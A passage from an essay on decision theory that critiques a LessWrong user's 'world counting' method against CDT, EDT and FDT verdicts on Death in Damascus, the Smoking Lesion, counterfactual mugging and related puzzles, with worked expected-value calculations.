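Fleeing is better when *d* is above 0.5005, and staying is better when it is below. She therefore needs to know *d*, whereas in Newcomb's problem two-boxing was better whatever the corresponding probability was. But *d* depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to stay, she thinks Death will be in Damascus, so she prefers to flee. Once she expects to flee, she thinks he will be in Aleppo, so she prefers to stay. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes the problem as one of decision instability.

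Causal decision theorists have a way to stop the loop. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) illustrates it with life worth $1,000 and a trip costing $1. Suppose the agent begins 90% confident that she will stay. Staying then has an expected value of $100, and fleeing $899. Her preference for fleeing is evidence about where Death will be, so rather than fleeing at once, she should become somewhat more confident that she will flee, recalculate, and repeat. If she adjusts gradually enough, she settles at a 50.05% probability of staying and 49.95% of fleeing, where the two options have equal expected value.

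Philosophers disagree about what she should do when she gets there. James Joyce thinks she may choose either city. Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what she should believe. Harper held that she should follow a mixed strategy, which means choosing between the cities at random with exactly those probabilities.

A mixed strategy gives her a stable state of mind, but it can't save her if Death also foresees the result of the randomizing. In the $1,000,000 version, she is certain to die and spends an average of $499.50 on travel. Yet when she chooses, she values each option at $499,500, as if she had about an even chance of living.

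### A coin that Death cannot predict

Now suppose traveling is free and someone offers to sell the agent a truly random coin. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land. Let *V* be the value of her life, *q* Death's accuracy when she chooses a city herself, and *f* the price of the coin.

- An agent who chooses for herself survives with probability 1 − *q*, which is worth (1 − *q*)*V*.
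- An agent who lets the coin choose survives with probability 1/2 wherever Death goes, which is worth *V*/2 − *f*.

The coin is worth buying if *V*/2 − *f* is greater than (1 − *q*)*V*, which means at any fee below

(*q* − 1/2)*V*

If a life is worth $1,000,000, the coin is worth $500,000 against a Death who always predicts correctly and $490,000 against one who is right 99% of the time. The coin is worth nothing if Death predicts no better than chance.

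According to CDT, she shouldn't pay even a dollar. Arif Ahmed used this against CDT in his 2014 article "Dicing with Death". Lu (2018) reproduces the proof in *On Dicing with Death*, setting the value of surviving at 10. Let *x* be the agent's probability that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10*x*, going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − *x*), and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. The values of staying and going add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which is always more than the coin is worth. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false, since buying the coin is plainly the rational choice.

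Wolfgang Schwarz, a defender of CDT, replied in a blog post, *Dicing with death*. He argues that the proof ignores how a CDT agent deliberates. She can't settle on either city, so she ends up undecided, and something other than reasoning has to break the tie. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee how the tie breaks but not how the coin lands. Schwarz works out the average payoffs under the other assumptions too, on the provisional view that a CDT agent stays undecided:

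| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

On this count, the CDT agent does better in two of the four situations and worse in one. But her lead depends on the assumption that an EDT agent can't choose to stay undecided. If staying undecided works like a free coin toss that Death can't predict, an EDT agent has every reason to do it too. Someone listing worlds would add the undecided agent to the list, then pick her in the top two rows and the coin buyer in the third.

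Schwarz then looks more closely at Ahmed's case, where Death foresees only the tie-break. An undecided agent now knows that she will die, so every definite option looks better to her than staying undecided. She can't settle on buying the coin either, because once she is confident that she will buy it, going straight to Aleppo looks just as safe and saves the fee. Since no state of mind is stable, Schwarz considers saying that decision theory is silent here, or adding a rule that ranks unstable states by how well the agent can expect to do in each. He says that buying the coin is best under that rule.

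This rule gives a sensible answer, but it is hard to see what makes it causal. It compares someone who has settled on the coin with someone who has settled on a city, each with the forecast that matches her state of mind, which in this example gives the totals from step 4. A case from Soares and Levinstein would make a causal decision theorist more uncomfortable with the rule. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. She values escaping Death at $1,000, and if she dies on Olympus she gets a conversation with the gods that she values at $1,501. Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than going to at least one of the cities, and Soares and Levinstein conclude that no standard version of CDT would allow it. Yet Death will be wherever she goes, so climbers end up with $500 and everyone else with nothing. Schwarz's rule would apparently recommend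 climbing too.

Lu defends CDT differently, by asking how Death could foresee which way the agent breaks a tie. If Death simulates her reasoning, he reaches the point where she is undecided and can get no further than she can. This would be a good objection if Death could simulate only her reasons. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, he predicts from detailed observation of the world's past state, and in a deterministic brain that state also determines how she breaks a tie, even if she can't tell in advance.

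Lu also compares two penalty kicks, each against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of her kick but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches her until she shoots, she should use it. If he chooses a direction when she walks onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would scar her without helping her score. Lu thinks Death is like this second goalkeeper. Many people will share the intuition, but perhaps because they doubt that anyone could save 99% of penalties with his eyes shut. If he can, and randomized kicks still beat him half the time, then kickers who use the gadget score about fifty times as often as those who don't.

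### The verdicts side by side

World counting agrees with FDT in every row below. It disagrees with EDT in the four cases where the agent learns something before she acts, but in each of them an EDT agent who ranked policies beforehand would reach shminux's answer. His method is therefore hard to distinguish from policy-ranking EDT on these problems. The Smoking Lesion is a better test of whether it is closer to FDT, because EDT and FDT disagree there even though the agent sees nothing before she acts.

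Most of the verdicts for the three theories come from Yudkowsky and Soares. The EDT and FDT verdicts on the coin follow Soares and Levinstein. An asterisk marks a reconstruction of a case that shminux names or implies but does not work through.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | World counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
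| Parfit's Hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| XOR Blackmail, letter received | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mechanical Blackmail, program running | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse* |
| Death in Damascus | Unstable; about even odds after deliberation | Stay | Stay | Stay* |
| Coin that Death cannot predict, small fee | Don't buy | Buy | Buy | Buy* |

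## Which worlds are possible, and how probable they are

The result of world counting depends mostly on steps 2 and 3, in which the agent rules out the impossible worlds and assigns probabilities to the rest. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the problem description determines which worlds are possible and how probable they are. In other problems, the person listing the worlds has to decide more of this herself, and shminux wants her to do so without using causes or counterfactuals.

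One of his own examples shows how little a bare list can give. An absent-minded driver will come to two exits that look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. In *Decisions are not about changing the world*, shminux lists three worlds with these payoffs and says that we learn which one the driver lives in by watching him. But a driver who follows a fixed rule does the same thing at both exits, so he never reaches the world worth 4. He has to randomize. If he drives on with probability *c* at each exit, his expected payoff is

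4*c*(1 − *c*) + *c*² = 4*c* − 3*c*²

The driver's expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when *c* is 2/3. Finding this maximum requires working out how probable each world is for each kind of driver, which shminux doesn't do here. These probabilities at least follow from the driver's own rule, unlike those in the Smoking Lesion.

### The Smoking Lesion

An agent is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer, and smoking doesn't cause it. She can't observe the lesion directly or control whether she has it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

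Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that some philosophers turned to medical cases like this one because they thought intuitions about them were clearer than intuitions about Newcomb's boxes. The usual intuition is that she should smoke, and CDT and FDT agents do smoke.

Let *s* be the chance that she has the lesion given that she smokes, and *t* the chance given that she refrains.

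- Smoke: 1,000 + 1,000,000(0.99 − 0.98*s*)
- Refrain: 1,000,000(0.99 − 0.98*t*)

Smoking is better by

1,000 − 980,000(*s* − *t*)

so it wins only if *s* exceeds *t* by less than about 0.001. If 20% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion, and she goes by those figures, smoking looks $97,000 worse. If *s* equals *t*, smoking is $1,000 better however common the lesion is.

Shminux concludes that smoking has the higher expected utility, which requires *s* and *t* to be equal or very nearly so. People dispute whether the agent in this problem may treat them as equal. He says that it doesn't matter whether a lesion causes both the desire and the cancer, the desire causes the cancer, or the cancer causes the desire, because only the correlation between desire and cancer counts. He is right about those three cases, because in each the cancer goes with the desire, which she has or lacks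 whatever she does next. But if smoking itself caused the cancer, she should refrain, even though a survey might find the same cancer rates among smokers and non-smokers as before. To tell this case from the others, she has to know whether smoking adds any risk once the desire is there. She can infer that it doesn't from the problem's premise that the correlation is entirely due to a common cause, but that is a causal premise.

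In 2019, another LessWrong user similarly complained that shminux had cut the link between the lesion and the decision before counting, so the answer didn't come from counting alone. Shminux replied that he tries to write out every assumption and asked what he had missed. The equality of *s* and *t* seems to be an assumption he missed.

The same user thought shminux had also simplified the Cosmic Ray Problem before counting. An agent chooses between $1 and $100, and with a tiny probability *p* a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, after which she needs a $1,000 check-up. Shminux replaces the counterfactual in that description with an agent who attempts one thing, finds she has done the other, and realizes why. Attempting to take the $100 is then better by 99(1 − 2*p*) dollars, and the cost of the check-up cancels out. This is a sensible reading, but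 shminux now sorts agents by what they attempt, and the counting procedure doesn't specify that.

He also changes the payoffs in the Smoking Lesion, because he thinks it reasonable to assume that people without the lesion don't enjoy smoking and so gain nothing from it. One commenter objected that this assumption changes the problem. Shminux then lists eight worlds, one for each combination of smoking, lesion and cancer. Two other commenters noticed that he had given a payoff of zero to people with neither the lesion nor cancer, who should get $1,000,000 whether they smoke or not. One of them added that his probabilities didn't sum to 1, and suggested including the chance of having the lesion and stating that it is independent of smoking.

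Shminux later accepted that the million was missing but said that it made no difference. That is true only if *s* equals *t*. Without the million, people with the lesion average at least $10,000 and everyone else averages nothing. Smoking is then worth 11,000*s* and refraining 10,000*t*, so a correlation between smoking and the lesion counts in favor of smoking. With the million restored, smoking is worth 1,000*s* − 980,000(*s* − *t*) more than refraining, so the same correlation counts heavily against smoking.

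The *tickle defence* is an argument evidential decision theorists have for setting *s* equal to *t*. Ahmed's version in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* assumes that the lesion makes people smoke only by affecting what they want and believe, and that the agent knows what she wants and believes. She can then learn from her craving (the "tickle") everything about the lesion that she could learn from her smoking. Among people with the same craving and the same beliefs, smokers have the lesion no more often than abstainers do, so an EDT agent smokes too. If only people with the lesion love smoking, an agent who notices that she loves it knows she has the lesion. Then *s* and *t* are both 1, and with shminux's payoffs she compares $11,000 with $10,000.

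Either premise could be false. If everyone likes smoking and the lesion only makes the liking stronger, she may not be able to tell which kind of liking she has. Or the lesion might affect how she deliberates as well as what she wants, and then her decision is further evidence about whether she has it. Even a small departure from the premises could change the answer, since with the original payoffs a difference of 0.002 between *s* and *t* makes smoking $960 worse.

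The tickle defence also starts from what the agent knows about herself now, whereas in XOR Blackmail and Transparent Newcomb shminux starts from before the agent sees the evidence. He can avoid this inconsistency by comparing policies. With his payoffs, people who would smoke if they craved it do better on average than people who would abstain, by $1,000 times the probability of having the lesion. But this holds only if the lesion is equally common in both groups, which is the same disputed assumption applied to policies.

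Shminux might be able to keep the assumption without the causal language. According to Schwarz, Huw Price argued in 1992 that anyone who thinks the contents of Newcomb's box depend evidentially on her choice must also think they depend on it causally. If Price is right, a correlation that remains after the agent accounts for everything she knows about herself is, for her, causal. Shminux could then state the assumption as a fact about frequencies among people who are alike in their cravings and beliefs. He would still need that fact, and the only basis for it in the problem is the story about the lesion.

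### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a perfectly honest predictor called Omega tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, so it is asking her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet Omega again, and she hadn't heard of the arrangement before the toss, so she couldn't have bound herself to pay.

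| Kind of agent | Coin | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Heads | 1/2 | $10,000 |
| Would pay | Tails | 1/2 | −$100 |
| Would refuse | Heads | 1/2 | $0 |
| Would refuse | Tails | 1/2 | $0 |

Before anyone knows how the coin landed, paying has an expected value of $5,000 − $50 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of $0. Once she knows it was tails, only two rows remain, and refusing is $100 better. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents refuse, and UDT recommends paying.

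Under shminux's way of counting worlds, an agent should pay in XOR Blackmail. But when a commenter raised the case, shminux said that he was missing something and that the setup was unclear, then called it trivial and said that an agent who doesn't pay lives in the world with higher utility, whatever Omega says or does. His confusion was partly excusable, because the commenter had replaced the coin with the 1000th digit of pi and described the digit as even in one sentence and odd in another.

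Shminux's answer to the mugging looks more like a slip than a considered exception. In Transparent Newcomb, an agent's policy affects what she sees, whereas in the mugging the coin lands tails just as often for refusers as for payers. That difference might justify treating the mugging separately, but it doesn't explain his answer in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where he counts possible worlds starting from the desert even though a few non-payers reach the city and come out ahead.

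The mugging also raises the question of how far back to start counting possible worlds. One commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose an agent will meet one of the two, and let *n* be the chance that it is No-mega. Being willing to pay Omega has an expected value of $4,950(1 − *n*), and being unwilling has an expected value of $10,000*n*, so she should be willing to pay only if *n* is below about 0.33.

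One reply was that No-mega hardly matters once Omega is standing in front of her. But that uses evidence she got by meeting Omega. If she may use this evidence but not the result of the coin toss, she needs a rule for which evidence to use. Another commenter argued that she doesn't have to discard the meeting, because unseen predictors who would reward payers are about as likely as unseen predictors who would reward refusers, so their effects cancel out. This seems reasonable, but the judgment about how likely these predictors are has to come from outside the list of possible worlds.

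### A game between players who are not twins

The commenter who raised the mugging also asked what happens when two people who count worlds play each other. The first player sets *x* to 0 or 1, and the second sets *y* to 0 or 1. The first gets 9*y* − *x* and the second gets 10*x* − *y*.

| | *y* = 0 | *y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | 0, 0 | 9, −1 |
| *x* = 1 | −1, 10 | 8, 9 |

Choosing 1 lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 9 or 10, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The commenter made the payoffs unequal on purpose, so that the players couldn't simply treat themselves as twins. The worry was an infinite loop, because each player has to simulate the other to see what follows from each choice.

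Shminux answered that listing worlds doesn't require simulating anyone. He wrote down these four worlds and said, correctly, that their probabilities depend on what kind of players these are. He then suggested that players who randomize would reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing hers alone, and that here each player would be indifferent to what the other does. But no such mixed equilibrium exists, because each player gets 1 more by choosing 0, whatever the other does. Choosing 0 is therefore strictly dominant, and in the only equilibrium both choose 0 and get nothing. If both chose 1, they would get 8 and 9.

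World counting can recommend the better outcome only with a further premise. If unequal choices are impossible, step 2 leaves two worlds, one where both players get 0 and one where they get 8 and 9, so both do better choosing 1. If unequal choices are possible, the answer depends on the probability *m* that the other player's choice matches one's own, whichever choice one makes. The first player does better choosing 1 when *m* is above 5/9, and the second when it is above 0.55.

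In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the twins by definition reason the same way about the same problem. These two players may share a method, but they have different goals and face different numbers. Someone has to specify whether their choices are linked, which is the question subjunctive dependence in FDT is meant to answer. The commenter noted that shminux's four worlds leave out each player's beliefs about which worlds are possible, and that including them might bring the loop back.

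### Predictors who punish a way of thinking

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every situation. For example, a predictor could copy an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. They call such problems unfair and hope that some theory will match or beat its rivals in all fair problems, though they can't yet define fairness precisely.

Shminux thinks that listing worlds avoids the difficulty. He imagines a predictor who gives $100 to agents who use one decision theory, DT2, and nothing to those who use another, DT1. On another occasion the agent might meet the reverse. He lists four possible worlds, and if she meets each predictor once, her totals are:

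- She always uses DT1: $100.
- She always uses DT2: $100.
- She uses whichever theory the predictor rewards: $200.
- She uses whichever theory the predictor punishes: $0.

The third agent wins both times, and shminux concludes from this that some kind of agent always gets the maximum, however unfair the predictor is. But switching to whichever theory is rewarded is itself a way of deciding, and a predictor can punish that too.

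Shminux challenged readers to find a mechanism that would leave a world-counter worse off than someone else, and the commenter dxu described one. Omega copies a world-counting agent, A, and offers the copy a red button and a blue button. The button that Omega predicts A will press pays nothing, and the other pays $1,000,000. Omega then makes the real A the same offer. A always gets nothing, while an agent who picks at random gets $500,000 on average, and one who does the opposite of whatever A would do always gets $1,000,000.

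Another commenter pointed out that if the copy knows it is a copy, A can adopt the policy "red if I am the original, blue if I am the copy". A might also escape by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, as in the last version of Death in Damascus. Neither trick helps against the simpler mind-reader proposed elsewhere in the discussion, who tortures anyone who decides by counting worlds.

Shminux replied that he had meant only the worlds that every agent sees as possible, whatever her decision theory, and that a world where A goes unpunished isn't possible for A. This defends the claim but leaves it with little content, since A can't reach a better world than the best one open to her, and neither can a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares were asking how to compare agents when different outcomes are open to them. One commenter wondered whether there are any worlds that every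 agent considers possible, and doubted that an agent who considered only those worlds would do well.

### Open questions shared with updateless decision theory

The commenter who classed shminux's approach as a variant of UDT added that it therefore has UDT's usual problems. The first is how to construct the world that goes with each policy. Sometimes the description of the decision problem already determines these worlds. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* writes Newcomb's problem as a short program that calls the agent's decision procedure twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to calculate the payout. Replacing both calls with "one box" gives the possible world in which the agent gets $1,000,000, and replacing both with "both boxes" gives the one in which the agent gets $1,000.

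A program for the Smoking Lesion would have a separate line for the lesion, and the programmer would have to decide whether that line calls the agent's decision procedure. If it doesn't, the lesion is equally common under either policy, so smoking is the better choice. Outside of puzzles, the agent isn't given such a program, and writing one requires deciding which facts depend on her choice.

Shminux replied that there is one world for each kind of person the agent might turn out to be, and that she finds out which one she lives in as she works on the problem. The commenter didn't think this answered the question of how to get from a description of a situation to a list of worlds. An agent who knows her own program could treat its output as an unknown mathematical fact and choose the output that would be the best news. Researchers have studied a theory like this that uses a *logical inductor*,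 an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. According to the commenter, the theory behaves unpredictably for choices that the agent almost never makes, and it is not updateless in the right way.

The second problem concerns mathematical facts that the agent already knows. Suppose that in the mugging, Omega uses the 1000th digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even, it rewards her if she would have paid. She has worked out that the digit is odd. To count the worlds that were possible before she had this evidence, she must include the one where the digit is even, although it contradicts arithmetic. She could ask what a less informed version of herself would do, but that version might not be able to analyze the problem. The commenter said that nobody had yet specified how to do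 this, not that it was impossible.

Shminux saw no special difficulty, because possible worlds are part of an observer's model and people's models contain mistakes. When the commenter brought up a world where 1 + 1 = 3, he gave the example of a world in which every couple needs a chaperone. But in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, he had crossed out the worlds where the twins differ by comparing them to worlds where 1 = 2. If a model may contain false arithmetic, the agent needs some other reason to cross those worlds out. He gives one in his essay, which is that worlds with broken mathematics don't usefully match observations. By that standard, the world with an even digit should be crossed out too, and the agent can't count worlds as she would have before she knew the digit.

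In March 2021, shminux told another LessWrong user that a list of possible worlds has to include a probability for each. For Transparent Newcomb, he gave probability 1 to the world with a one-boxer and a million dollars, and probability 0 to the world with a two-boxer and a thousand dollars. He said this was enough to calculate expected values and find the best decision. But weighting the payoffs by those probabilities gives a single total of $1,000,000, with no separate total for two-boxing. Calculating the expected value of two-boxing requires the probability of each world *given* that the agent takes both boxes. Shminux did mention worlds "given decision X", but ordinary conditional probability is undefined here because his list gives two-boxing probability 0.
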